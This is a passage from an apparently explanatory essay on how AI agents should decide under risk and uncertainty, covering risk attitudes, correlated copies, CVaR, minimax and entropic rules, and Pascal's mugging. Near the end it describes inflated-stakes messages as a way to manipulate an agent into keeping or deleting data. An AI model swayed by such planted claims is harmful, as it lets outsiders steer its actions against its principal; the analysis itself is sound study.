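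Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, question whether her theory even explains the usual choices. They argue that it applies only when the outcomes include everything the person cares about, and that it is then hard to make it recommend what most people choose.

The objection about choices over time, which the philosopher R. A. Briggs presses, is more practical. Take someone with r(p) = p² who values $5 million twice as much as $1 million and so prefers the certain million to the gamble. Before choosing, she can accept a small bonus and learn whether the draw is among the 89% of cases in which both options pay $1 million. If it isn't, she will have to choose between a certain million and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, and she will prefer to gamble. To stop herself from gambling later, she turns down the bonus and the information. Yet she could have had the bonus and the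 certain million by accepting the offer and then declining to gamble.

Buchak's reply depends on what counts as an option. A person who can adopt a plan and stick to it takes the bonus and keeps the certain million. If she can't bind her later self, she can never choose both, so refusing the offer is the best she can do. Buchak concedes that anyone who accepts this second defence must give up the idea that rationality requires a person's choices to fit together well over time. A developer may be able to avoid the problem by building an agent that records a plan and keeps to it.

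Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that such planning also undermines the theory because, if people judge whole courses of action instead of single gambles, many separate risks tend to average out. Risk-weighted theory then leads to nearly the same choices as expected utility theory, and would matter mostly for rare, large decisions.

### Whose attitude to risk

An agent needs some attitude to risk, and its developer's attitude may not suit its principal. In experiments by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, 56–81% of people were risk-averse and only 6–15% were risk-seeking. Recent AI models tend to be closer to risk-neutral, though *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) found Claude Opus 5 to be an exception.

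*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares two roles for an agent. A proxy represents its user and should take the risks the user would take. A tool only has to deliver good results, so its developer can set its attitude to risk or offer a choice of settings.

The case for following the principal's attitude to risk is strongest if people care about the risks themselves as well as the outcomes. Suppose a financial adviser secretly bets a cautious client's savings and wins. The adviser has done no damage if the client cares only about money, but has wronged the client if they also care about not being exposed to such risks. Clatterbuck and colleagues add that users are more likely to trust an agent that shares their attitude to risk, and to accept responsibility for what it does.

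But a principal's attitudes can conflict. Someone who avoids every short-term loss may retire with too little. In hypothetical results for 1970–2014 that Clatterbuck and colleagues take from the broker Charles Schwab, $10,000 grew to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio and $892,000 in an aggressive one. The conservative portfolio's worst loss was 14%, and the aggressive one's was 44%. Attitudes are also hard to measure, since people's choices between hypothetical lotteries vary with the method and predict their real choices poorly. Asking people about their general attitude to risk gives steadier but coarser answers. For the ordering agent, it might be enough to ask whether the owner would pay $14.80 a week on average to avoid a 3% chance of losing $800.

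When the agent doesn't know its principal's attitude to risk, Buchak's principle is to choose as if the principal had the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. In her example, a driver who finds the back seatbelts broken needs the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but doesn't need permission to get the belts repaired and arrive late.

Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the principle counts the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of depriving them of gains. An owner who can easily absorb an $800 loss would pay about $770 a year for protection they don't want. Caution is easier to defend as a temporary default, when the possible loss is severe and the agent can't ask in time.

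A principal's tolerance for risk doesn't settle how much risk other people should bear. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that speeds because its passenger is very anxious about being late. The car reduces the passenger's risk of arriving late by endangering everyone else on the road. They recommend that developers limit the risk attitudes an agent can adopt, even if the user wants something more reckless.

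An agent should at least count other people's losses in full. Suppose deleting a database that is still in use would cost the principal $5,000 and its customers another $20,000. Counting the customers' losses raises how confident the agent must be that the database is unused, from 99.8% to 99.96%, before deleting it now is better than waiting a week. Even above that threshold, the customers haven't agreed to the risk, and the expected cost doesn't measure whether imposing it on them is fair.

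### Many copies and shared errors

A developer whose agents make thousands of decisions has a reason to prefer risk neutrality, even if each user would be cautious. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, imagines a rescue centre that can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Many people would choose to save the one, and she thinks this is reasonable for a single decision. But over 100 independent emergencies, taking the chance every time saves 150 people on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than the 100 that the safe option would save.

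This argument depends on the emergencies being independent. A coin-toss bet that wins $1,000 on heads and loses $750 on tails gains $125 on average but has a 50% chance of a loss. Over 100 such bets, each with its own toss, the chance of an overall loss falls to about 7%. If a single toss decides all 100 bets, the chance stays at 50%, and the loss would be $75,000.

Copies of an AI agent can resemble 100 bets on one toss. They may share a model, a data source and instructions, so an event that one copy overlooks may be one they all overlook. If each copy's loss has a standard deviation of σ and every pair of losses has a correlation of c, the variance of the average loss across n copies is:

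σ² × (c + (1 − c)/n)

Adding copies shrinks only the second term. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 copies spread the risk about as well as ten independent ones.

Suppose a chain of 1,000 shops uses copies of the ordering agent, each 97% sure of a drop. If the shops' outcomes are independent, ordering 60 everywhere has only about a 0.1% chance in a given week of costing more than ordering 100 everywhere. If the forecasts are all right or all wrong together, the chance is 3%, and the shortage costs $800,000. A chain with $500,000 in the bank is then in the same position as the single shop with $500.

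Copies of an agent can also share a wrong probability even when their outcomes are independent. If the true chance of a drop is 90% in every shop, ordering 60 costs the chain about $44,000 a week more on average than ordering 100. More shops make the weekly total more predictable but don't correct the forecast.

Separate limits on each copy of an agent don't prevent ruin. If five copies of a trading agent each stake 20% of the same principal's wealth on the same event, together they have staked all of it. The principal has to limit their combined stake, based on the chance that they are all wrong at once.

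## Decision rules that protect against the worst cases

Suppose the ordering agent is 99% sure that demand will drop. Ordering 60 units then has an expected cost of $8, compared with $39.60 for ordering 100. If the 99% is sound and the shop can absorb an $800 loss, the agent should order 60. Robust rules are meant for agents and principals who don't want to rely on an estimate like that 99%. These rules all give the $800 loss more than 1% weight, but how much more varies greatly from rule to rule.

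### Minimax

An agent that follows minimax finds the worst result of each action and picks the action whose worst result is least bad:

choose the action that minimizes (maximum cost over all possible outcomes)

Ordering 60 can cost $800 and ordering 100 can cost at most $40, so the agent orders 100. It would do the same at 99.9999% confidence, because the formula contains no probabilities. (If the agent can order any whole number of units, minimax gives 99, which can cost at most $39.)

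The statistician Abraham Wald proposed the minimax rule, which picks the option with the least bad worst case, in 1950 for situations where the probabilities are unknown or don't exist. *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* (Barlevy, 2010) illustrates it with a puzzle by the mathematician Richard Bellman. A hiker wakes up in a dense forest, one mile from a long straight road, and doesn't remember which direction the road is in. If the hiker walks a mile in any direction and then follows a circle around the starting point, they will reach the road within 1 + 2π miles, or about 7.28. In 1957 John Isbell found a path that always reaches the road within about 6.40 miles.

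Minimax is attractive for the hiker, who has no forecast to ignore, but the ordering agent has one. The economist Lars Svensson has objected that very unlikely possibilities can determine what a robust policy does. Barlevy replies that nobody can call the worst case unlikely without giving it a probability, which the user of minimax claims to be unable to do. That reply works for the hiker but not for an agent that has just put the chance at 1%. For ordering stock, minimax makes more sense when the agent has no usable forecast, as with a product that nobody has sold before.

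Another economist, Christopher Sims, objects that minimax can break the "sure-thing principle", the principle that someone who would choose A over B whichever way an event turned out should also choose A before knowing how it turns out. Sims still thinks robust rules are useful for working out what beliefs would justify the robust choice and then asking whether those beliefs are credible. For the ordering agent, ordering 100 has the lower expected cost whenever the chance that demand stays at 100 is above about 4.8%. The principal can therefore ask whether the agent's 1% might really be that high. If the agent's record supports the higher estimate, expected cost alone justifies ordering 100.

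An unavoidable cost can also change which option minimax picks. Suppose a drop in demand would cost the shop an extra $1,000 in cancelled contracts, whatever the agent orders. Ordering 60 now costs at most $1,000 and ordering 100 at most $1,040, so minimax switches to 60.

Leonard Savage's alternative, minimax regret, avoids this. Regret is the cost of an action minus the lowest cost the agent could have achieved in the same outcome. The maximum regret is $800 for ordering 60 and $40 for ordering 100, with or without the contracts, so the agent orders 100 in both cases. The rule still doesn't use probabilities.

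### CVaR

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) uses the forecast but focuses on its worst outcomes. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) defines it using an older measure, value at risk (VaR). For a probability level β, VaR is the smallest amount such that the loss has at least probability β of being no greater than it. CVaR is the average of the losses beyond that amount, so at β = 90% it is the average over the worst 10% of cases.

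If the agent orders 60, the worst 10% of cases consist of the 1% in which the shop loses $800 and another 9% in which it loses nothing, so the average loss is $80. If the agent orders 100, the shop loses $40 in each of the worst 10% of cases, so the agent orders 100. It would order 60 only if its confidence were above 99.5%, because the average loss from ordering 60 would then be below $40.

Rockafellar and Uryasev show how to calculate CVaR without finding VaR first:

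CVaR = the minimum over a of: a + E[max(loss − a, 0)] / (1 − β)

For ordering 60, the minimum is at a = $0, which gives $0 + $8/0.1 = $80. For ordering 100, it is at a = $40, which gives $40 + $0 = $40. Rockafellar and Uryasev assume that losses vary smoothly, but the formula also works for losses that jump between values, like these. The formula's main practical advantage is that a computer can search for the best action and the best a at the same time. With a finite list of scenarios, that search is often a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

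Choosing by VaR alone would lead to the opposite decision. The 90% VaR is $0 for ordering 60, because the $800 loss is less than 10% likely, and $40 for ordering 100. VaR can also make a combination of risks look worse than its parts. If a shop has a 6% chance of losing $800, its 90% VaR is $0. Two such shops with independent risks have an 11.6% chance of at least one loss, so their combined 90% VaR is $800.

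CVaR can also be written as a worst case over forecasts. Let s be the share of cases in the tail, here 10%. Then:

CVaR = the maximum expected loss under any reweighted forecast in which no outcome's probability exceeds 1/s times its original value

The maximum comes from raising the probability of the largest loss as far as the limit allows, then that of the next largest, until the total is 100%. The new forecast then contains only the worst share s of the old one. In the ordering example, the chance that demand stays at 100 can rise tenfold, from 1% to 10%, and 10% of $800 is $80.

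A rule like this is called distributionally robust because it protects against errors in the probabilities instead of preparing for one outcome. The value of s reflects how wrong the forecast might be.

| Share of worst cases averaged | Most a probability can be multiplied by | Confidence needed to order 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 95.2% |
| 50% | 2 | 97.5% |
| 10% | 10 | 99.5% |
| 1% | 100 | 99.95% |

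*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses CVaR to train models and points out that no single share of worst outcomes to average over suits every task.

CVaR matters most when losses are lopsided. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that when losses are normally distributed and the required average return is a binding constraint, the portfolio with the lowest CVaR also has the lowest variance. Losses from an order that usually costs nothing and occasionally costs $800 are far from normally distributed, so minimizing CVaR and minimizing variance can lead to different decisions about it.

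### The entropic rule

The entropic rule uses every outcome but lets large costs count more than proportionally. The score of an action, with lower scores better, is:

θ × ln E[e^(cost/θ)]

θ is an amount of money that sets the degree of caution. With θ at $200, an $800 loss contributes e⁴, or about 54.6, and no loss contributes 1. Ordering 60 scores 200 × ln(0.99 + 0.01 × 54.6), or about $86. Ordering 100 has the lower score, about $40, so the agent orders 100. It would switch to 60 if its confidence were above about 99.6%.

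When θ is very large, the scores are almost the same as expected costs. As θ approaches zero, the score approaches the largest possible cost, so the rule becomes minimax. At 99% confidence, the agent orders 100 if θ is below about $290 and 60 if θ is higher.

The rule comes from control engineering, where David Jacobson used an exponential cost in 1973 to design controllers that avoid large errors. Engineers call this risk-sensitive control. In the 1980s they developed H-infinity control, which limits how much damage the worst disturbance of a given size can do, without using probabilities. Keith Glover and John Doyle connected the two methods in 1988.

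The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent gave the exponential cost a different meaning, as a response to doubts about the forecast. As Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, show, the rule is equivalent to a game against an imaginary opponent who is allowed to change the probabilities. In terms of costs:

score = the maximum over all forecasts q of: (expected cost under q) − θ × (relative entropy of q from the agent's forecast p)

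Relative entropy measures how much a forecast q differs from a forecast p. It is the sum of q × ln(q/p) over all outcomes, and it is zero only when q and p are the same. The opponent tries to make the cost high but incurs a penalty of θ for each unit of relative entropy, so a small θ means a small penalty for pessimism.

The opponent does best by multiplying each outcome's probability by e^(cost/θ), then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. If the agent orders 60, this raises the chance that demand stays at 100 from 1% to 35.5%. The expected cost rises to $284.37, and subtracting the $198.53 penalty gives the score of about $86. If the agent orders 100, a drop is the bad outcome, so the opponent raises the chance of a drop from 99% to 99.2%. Hansen and Sargent quote a description of this reweighting as a statistical version of Murphy's law.

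Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2006), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, compare several such games. In one common version, the opponent can change the forecast without penalty but must keep the relative entropy below a fixed limit. The version with a penalty is called "multiplier preferences", and the version with a limit is called "constraint preferences".

Unlike CVaR, the entropic rule becomes more cautious as the stakes grow. Suppose the order is for a business ten times as large, so the possible losses are $8,000 and $400. CVaR over the worst 10% also rises tenfold, to $800 and $400. With θ still at $200, the entropic scores become about $7,080 and $398, so the rule is now far more cautious. If a developer gives the same θ to agents with different budgets, the agents will treat the same proportional risk differently.

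An observer can't tell from the agent's choices whether it doubts its forecast or dislikes risk. Hansen and Sargent point out that the entropic rule ranks actions in the same order as someone who fully trusts the forecast and maximizes the expected value of an exponential utility function. QuantEcon's online lecture *Doubts or Variability?* describes a long dispute over this. In 2000 Thomas Tallarini found that he could explain the returns on American shares and safe bonds only by assuming a risk-aversion parameter of about 50 or 75, depending on how he modelled consumption. Robert Lucas objected that nobody had found such high values in people's portfolios, insurance or wages. Barillas and colleagues replied in 2009 that moderate doubts about the model of the economy could have the same effect as extreme risk aversion.

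An agent that hedges because it doubts its forecast should hedge less as evidence for the forecast builds up, but one that hedges because its principal dislikes large losses may have no reason to hedge less.

### How much doubt the data allow

Because θ is hard to choose by introspection, Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, propose setting it using "detection-error probabilities", so that the decision rule guards only against rival models that the available data can't easily rule out.

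In the procedure QuantEcon describes, the modeller picks a value of θ and works out the opponent's forecast. They then imagine a data set the same size as their real one, which could have come from either the original model or the opponent's. A statistical test picks the model under which those data are more likely. The detection-error probability is how often the test picks the wrong model, averaged over the two models. At 50%, the models are indistinguishable. Near zero, the data would almost certainly reveal the opponent's model, so there is little reason to worry about it.

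In QuantEcon's main example, the data are 235 quarters of American consumption, and the opponent lowers the average of the quarterly shocks by w standard deviations. The detection-error probability is then Φ(−w√235/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 10% when w is about 0.17. With four times as much data, a shift half as large would be equally hard to detect.

By the same method, $200 is a very cautious value of θ for the ordering agent. At that value, the opponent's model gives a 35.5% chance that demand stays at 100, compared with 1% in the agent's model. With five comparable forecasts, the test picks the wrong model about 8% of the time. That error rate falls to about 4% with ten forecasts and below 1% with twenty.

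Suppose the agent has 50 comparable forecasts with independent outcomes, and the principal wants a detection-error probability of 10%. The opponent can then claim a chance of at most about 7.3%, which corresponds to a θ of about $390. The scores are now about $26 for ordering 60 and $40 for ordering 100, so the agent should order 60.

The version with a limit on relative entropy gives a different answer here. It lets the opponent use the 7.3% without a penalty, so ordering 60 has a worst expected cost of about $58 and the agent orders 100. With about 100 comparable forecasts, the rival that gives a 10% detection-error probability falls to about 5%, and the two orders cost about the same. With many more forecasts, the agent should order 60 under this version too. The principal therefore needs to choose between the versions and set the detection-error probability.

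A value of θ that suits one task may not suit another. In QuantEcon's calculations, a detection-error probability of 5% corresponds to a risk-aversion parameter of about 44 if consumption follows a random walk, but about 215 if it tends to return to a trend. QuantEcon recommends keeping the detection-error probability constant when comparing models and letting θ change.

### A range of probabilities

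People often prefer to bet when they know the odds, a tendency economists call ambiguity aversion. Daniel Ellsberg drew attention to it in 1961 by comparing a lottery with a known chance of winning to one with the same prizes but an unknown chance. Many people avoid the second lottery, and no single estimate of its odds can explain their choices.

Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the best-known theory of such choices in 1989. In their maxmin expected utility, the decision-maker has a set C of probability distributions and chooses the action with the highest value of:

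the minimum, over all P in C, of the expected utility under P

They derive this from assumptions about preferences, two of which replace the independence axiom of expected utility theory. "Certainty independence" means that mixing two gambles with the same sure thing, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better. "Uncertainty aversion" means that someone who is indifferent between two gambles will consider a mixture of them at least as good as either, and may prefer it. For example, suppose an urn holds an unknown mix of red and black balls. Someone who is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black may prefer to toss a fair coin to decide which to bet on, because the chance of winning is then 50% whatever the urn contains.

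The maxmin rule picks an order in the case where Truman Bewley's agent kept its standing order. If the chance of a drop is anywhere between 85% and 97%, the highest expected cost is $120 for ordering 60 and $38.80 for ordering 100. A maxmin agent therefore orders 100, whether its standing order is 60 or 100. If the range is 97% to 99.9%, the highest expected costs are $24 and $39.96, so it orders 60, again regardless of its standing order.

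Most of the rules above are special cases or close relatives of maxmin. If C contains only one forecast, maxmin is ordinary expected utility. If C contains every possible forecast, it is minimax. CVaR restricts C by limiting how far any probability can rise, and constraint preferences restrict it by limiting relative entropy. The theory doesn't determine which set to use. Barlevy stresses that it shows only that someone can follow such a rule consistently. Whether to do so is a matter of taste, and for an AI agent the relevant taste is the principal's.

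Maxmin's main weakness is that the most pessimistic model in the set can determine the choice, however implausible that model is. Suppose the agent gives a 90% weight to a model in which demand has a 0.5% chance of staying at 100, and a 10% weight to one in which the chance is 5.5%. The weighted average is still 1%. Ordering 60 has an expected cost of $4 under the first model and $44 under the second, while ordering 100 has an expected cost of at most $39.80 under either. The maxmin agent compares the highest expected cost of each order, $44 and $39.80, and orders 100. It would do the same if the pessimistic model had a weight of one in a million.

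Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, keep the weights. Their decision-maker chooses the action with the highest value of:

E_μ[φ(E_π[u])]

The inner average is the expected utility under one model, π. The outer average applies φ to that figure for each model and weights the results by μ. If φ is a straight line, the rule is equivalent to expected utility. If φ bends downwards, a model with a bad expected result counts for more than its weight. The weights describe what the decision-maker believes and the shape of φ describes how much they dislike not knowing which model is right, whereas maxmin combines both in the single set C.

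One choice of φ applies the entropic formula to the models' expected costs. With θ at $200, ordering 60 scores $8.38 and ordering 100 scores about $39.60, so the agent orders 60. Even with θ at $10, which represents extreme aversion to ambiguity for costs of this size, ordering 60 scores only $22.50.

When the agent applied the entropic formula to the outcomes, a θ of $200 gave a score of $86 for the same order and the same average forecast. The scores differ because an outcome can cost $800, while neither model has an expected cost above $44. Hansen and Sargent distinguish between two kinds of doubt: an agent may be unsure how much weight to give each of its models, or it may suspect that all of them are wrong. The second kind requires much more protection here, so a developer has to know which kind the agent has before choosing θ.

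### When a robust rule calls for a larger response

In the ordering example, the robust choice is to leave the order unchanged, but only because it is already 100. If the standing order were 60, the same calculations would require the agent to change it. More generally, whether uncertainty calls for a smaller or larger response depends on what is uncertain.

In William Brainard's model, a policymaker who is unsure how strongly an action will work does less than one who is sure. In the earlier example, the gap was 10 units and the best response was 8 units of effort, or 80% of the full response. In general, the best fraction is k²/(k² + σ²), where k is the action's average effect (1 in the example) and σ is the standard deviation of that effect (0.5).

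A minimax policymaker may do more than Brainard's with the same information. Suppose a unit of effort closes either 0.5 or 1.5 units of the 10-unit gap, with equal chances, which gives the same average and standard deviation. Brainard's response of 8 units could leave a gap of 6. Ten units would either leave a gap of 5 or overshoot by 5, so the minimax policymaker chooses the full response of 10. The average squared miss is then higher, at 25 compared with 20 for Brainard's response.

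Barlevy works out the minimax response for any range of effects. If the effect is certain to be positive, the minimax response is the gap divided by the midpoint of the range. For a gap of 10, a range of 0.5 to 2.5 gives a response of 6.7 units, and a range of 0.2 to 1.2 gives 14.3 units. If the effect might be negative, meaning the action could make things worse, the minimax response is to do nothing.

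Uncertainty about what will happen without action tends to favour a larger response. Suppose a shop has a backlog of 10 late deliveries. Clearing r of them today costs r², and whatever remains is multiplied by a factor a by tomorrow, when it costs the square of its size. The agent minimizes:

r² + E[a²] × (10 − r)²

If a is exactly 1, the best choice is to clear 5 deliveries today. If a is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chances, its average is still 1, but the average of a² rises to 1.25, and an agent that averages over both values does best by clearing about 5.6. A minimax agent prepares for 1.5 and clears about 6.9. Uncertainty now makes waiting riskier than acting, so both agents clear more deliveries today than they would if a were known to be 1.

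Economists found similar results for central banks. Barlevy lists several early papers on robust monetary policy, including one by Marc Giannoni in 2002, in which a policymaker who fears the worst case should react more strongly to news. In 2007 Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, noted that worries about worst cases can amplify a policy response. Ulf Söderström found in 2002 that some kinds of uncertainty also call for a stronger response when the probabilities are known, so his policymaker needs no robust rule. Barlevy argues that the stronger responses came from the particular economies in these models and not from robustness, since a robust policymaker in Brainard's setting can also react less strongly.

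The instruction "be cautious" is incomplete for an AI agent because the right action depends on what the agent is unsure about. If it is unsure whether a software fix will work, it may be right to apply the fix to a few machines first, but if it is unsure how fast a fault will spread, it may be right to act on all of them at once.

### Plans that CVaR can reverse

An agent that uses CVaR can abandon its own plan even though nothing has happened that the plan didn't allow for. Suppose it is planning on Monday for an order it will place on Wednesday. There is a 10% chance that a report on Tuesday will cast some doubt on the drop in demand. If the report comes, the chance of a drop will be 98%. If it doesn't, a drop will be certain and the agent will order 60.

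On Monday, the agent compares two plans by their average loss in the worst 10% of cases (CVaR). If it orders 60 even after a report, it has a 0.2% chance of losing $800, which gives a CVaR of $16. If it orders 100 after a report, it has a 9.8% chance of losing $40, which gives a CVaR of $39.20. It therefore plans to order 60 whether or not it gets a report.

Once the report arrives, ordering 60 has a 2% chance of losing $800, which gives a CVaR of $160. Ordering 100 has a CVaR of $40, so the agent orders 100. On Monday, the worst 10% of cases were exactly those with a report, so the agent averaged over all of them. On Wednesday, it averages over only the worst tenth of those, which were Monday's worst 1%.

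This inconsistency can cost money. On Monday, the agent would pay up to $23.20 to lock in an order of 60, and after the report it would pay up to $120 to get out of that commitment.

A developer can have the agent commit to its Monday plan if the principal accepts that the agent will sometimes act against its current CVaR. Alternatively, the agent can start from the last decision and work backwards, applying CVaR at each step to the results of the step after it. This makes its plans consistent, but its caution builds up, because the worst tenth of the worst tenth is the worst 1%. Over many steps, the agent may plan almost entirely for disaster.

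The entropic rule doesn't have this problem when the agent adds up its costs and evaluates the total at the end, as long as θ stays the same. With θ at $200, the Monday scores are about $20 for ordering 60 after a report and $4 for ordering 100. The Wednesday scores are about $146 and $39, so the agent plans on Monday to order 100 and does so on Wednesday. Consistency is harder when the agent must also estimate something it can't observe. In *Robust hidden Markov LQG problems*, Hansen, Mayer and Sargent (2010) compare four games of this kind, and in three of them the opponent's worst-case beliefs about the hidden state are inconsistent over time.

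### The price of protection

At 99% confidence, ordering 100 units instead of 60 costs the shop an average of $31.60. Each of the 40 extra units has a 99% chance of wasting $1 and a 1% chance of saving $20, so it costs 79 cents on average. The $31.60 total is the price of protection, the expected value the agent gives up to avoid the large loss.

| Rule | Order 60 | Order 100 | Choice at 99% | Confidence needed to order 60 |
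|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $8 | $39.60 | 60 | 95.2% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | $80 | $40 | 100 | 99.5% |
| Entropic, θ = $200 | $86 | $40 | 100 | 99.6% |
| Minimax | $800 | $40 | 100 | never orders 60 |

Only the expected-cost figures are amounts the shop should expect to pay. The others are scores for ranking the orders, so the CVaR figures don't mean the shop would save $40 by ordering 100.

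The price rises with confidence, from $14.80 at 97% to $39.16 at 99.9%, because the loss becomes less likely while the extra stock remains almost certain to go to waste. The CVaR agent pays at most about $35.80, since it switches to 60 at 99.5%, and the entropic agent at most about $36.50. The minimax agent pays almost the full $40 when the loss is very unlikely.

Over 52 such weeks, an agent that always orders 100 costs the shop about $1,640 more than one that always orders 60. The extra stock prevents about $416 of shortages on average but costs about $2,060.

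The price of this protection assumes that the 99% figure is right. If the true figure is 90%, ordering 100 saves the shop $44 a week. For an owner who thinks either figure could be right, ordering 100 costs less on average only if the chance that the true figure is 90% is more than about 42%. At that point, the average chance that demand stays at 100 is 4.8%, and the two orders cost the same on average.

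A principal can also decide how much money to give up on average and let the agent buy as much protection as that covers. Rockafellar and Uryasev do this in their investment example, looking for the portfolio with the lowest CVaR among those that return an average of at least 1.1% a month. A shop owner could let the agent give up an average of $20 a week. At 79 cents a unit, this pays for 25 extra units, so the agent orders 85. The largest possible loss falls from $800 to $300, and the CVaR over the worst 10% of cases falls from $80 to $52.50.

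## Very improbable disasters and the cost of too much caution

In the ordering example, the largest possible loss was $800. Deciding where hedging should stop is harder when nobody knows how large the loss could be. Suppose an agent is about to save $600 by deleting a database that it has good evidence nobody uses. It then reads a claim that the deletion will bring down a payment network and cost $1 trillion. The agent gives the claim a one-in-a-billion chance of being true. The expected loss is still $1,000, more than the $600 saving, so the agent keeps the database.

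If the agent had given the claim one chance in a trillion, the sender could have got the same result by writing "$1 quadrillion". The agent's knowledge of the database hardly matters any more, because it concerns a loss of only $5,000.

### Pascal's mugging

Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name Eliezer Yudkowsky coined in a 2007 blog post. In Bostrom's (2009) dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day of life to Pascal. The mugger claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has them and will keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for the wallet. Pascal's expected gain is 100 days, which is more than the one day the wallet is worth to him, so he hands it over.

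Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal has a good defence. He gives a 1-in-1,000 chance that the mugger would repay him tenfold, but a much lower chance of a 2,000-fold repayment. If the probability falls as fast as the promise grows, exaggerating gains the mugger nothing. The mugger gets around this by asking how likely he is to keep any promise, however extravagant, and only then naming the reward.

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* builds a mugging from plausible facts about humanity's long-term future, so the problem doesn't depend on magic. In *Bounding the Long Tail*, Razdan treats such offers as a way to exploit AI agents.

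Correcting for overconfidence helps, but not enough to rule out every mugging. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, points out that someone who is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low will overestimate tiny probabilities on average. The mean of 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ is 3.7 times the middle value. In Russell's simplest model, half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, but Pascal can't tell them apart. When he guesses the higher figure, he should halve it. He should then refuse an offer that seemed worth 1.5 wallets, because it is worth only 0.75, but an offer that seemed worth 100 wallets is still worth 50. When he guesses the lower figure, he should multiply it by about 5,000, which makes the least trustworthy muggers the best ones to deal with. Larger errors can justify larger discounts, but in these models the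 discount is always finite, so a mugger can overcome it by promising more.

### The case for following expected value

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every way of avoiding this result has a drawback. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for a 99.8% chance of 100 years, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance by a thousandth of its value. Every trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the chance of getting any extra life is less than one in 10²¹.

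Beckstead and Thomas call a theory "reckless" if it recommends giving up any sure good for an arbitrarily small chance of something sufficiently better. A theory is "timid" if at some point it refuses to accept a tiny cut in probability, however large the gain in return. A theory that is neither must deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

The same chain works for losses. Most people would rather lose $100 for certain than face a 99.9% chance of losing $1,000, and would rather face that than a 99.8% chance of losing $10,000. If they accept every step, they should pay $100 to avoid a less than 1 in 10²¹ chance of a vast loss. For a shop's own money the chain soon stops, because the shop can't lose more than it owns. Harm to other people has no such obvious limit, and Beckstead and Thomas doubt that extra years of suffering become less bad as they add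 up.

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues for accepting the reckless answer. One example is a choice between spending $2,000 to prevent one malaria death for certain and spending it on research with a minuscule chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Most people find choosing the research absurd, but Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

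Wilkinson also presents a dilemma for anyone who would never give up saving ten lives for certain in return for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving more, however many more. If they would give up saving one life for the same chance of saving a large enough number, their choice reverses when every number of lives is multiplied by ten, although the structure of the choice is the same. If they wouldn't give up any sure benefit, however small, then at some point between certainty and one in a billion, they must consider a trivial benefit at least as good as an astronomical benefit that is only very slightly less probable.

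The reversal is reasonable for money, as Wilkinson accepts, because the tenth dollar can matter less than the first. It is harder to defend for lives, since the tenth life is worth as much as the first. The argument is therefore much stronger for an agent whose mistakes could kill people than for one that can only waste its owner's money.

An agent that follows expected value without limit can also act inconsistently. Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes a game in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads and receives 2 happy lives if that takes one flip, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. The average prize is infinite. An improved version always gives one more life. After playing the improved version, the agent has a finite prize and would pay $100 to swap it for a new play of the ordinary game. Knowing this in advance, the agent pays $50 to prevent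 the swap, although it could have kept the improved game for free by declining every offer. The example requires prizes with no upper limit, and Kosonen leaves open how much such cases show about finite ones.

### Limiting how bad a loss can count

One solution is to bound utility so that no loss counts as more than a fixed amount. If the database agent treats every loss above $10 million as a loss of $10 million, a one-in-a-billion disaster has an expected cost of at most one cent, however large a loss the message describes.

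The main objection is that the agent ignores any loss above the limit. Suppose the limit is $10 million, and the agent must choose between a certain loss of $10 million and a gamble with a 99% chance of losing $1 billion and a 1% chance of losing nothing. The agent takes the gamble because it counts the expected loss as $9.9 million, although the actual expected loss is $990 million. Beckstead and Thomas consider this kind of risk-seeking especially implausible. Raising the limit to $1 trillion makes such choices rarer, but the agent then counts the full $1,000 expected loss from the message again.

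A bound on the total value of the world also makes choices depend on things the agent can't affect. If past events have already brought the total close to the bound, helping people now adds almost nothing to it. Wilkinson objects that nobody should need to study ancient Egypt to decide what to do today. A similar dependence makes sense for a company's own money, because a company that has already lost nearly everything has little left to protect. But a bound based on what the company can lose would ignore further losses that fall on its customers.

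### Ignoring small probabilities

Another solution is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and Bradley Monton defended it in 2019. With a cut-off of one in a million, the database agent ignores the message and deletes the database.

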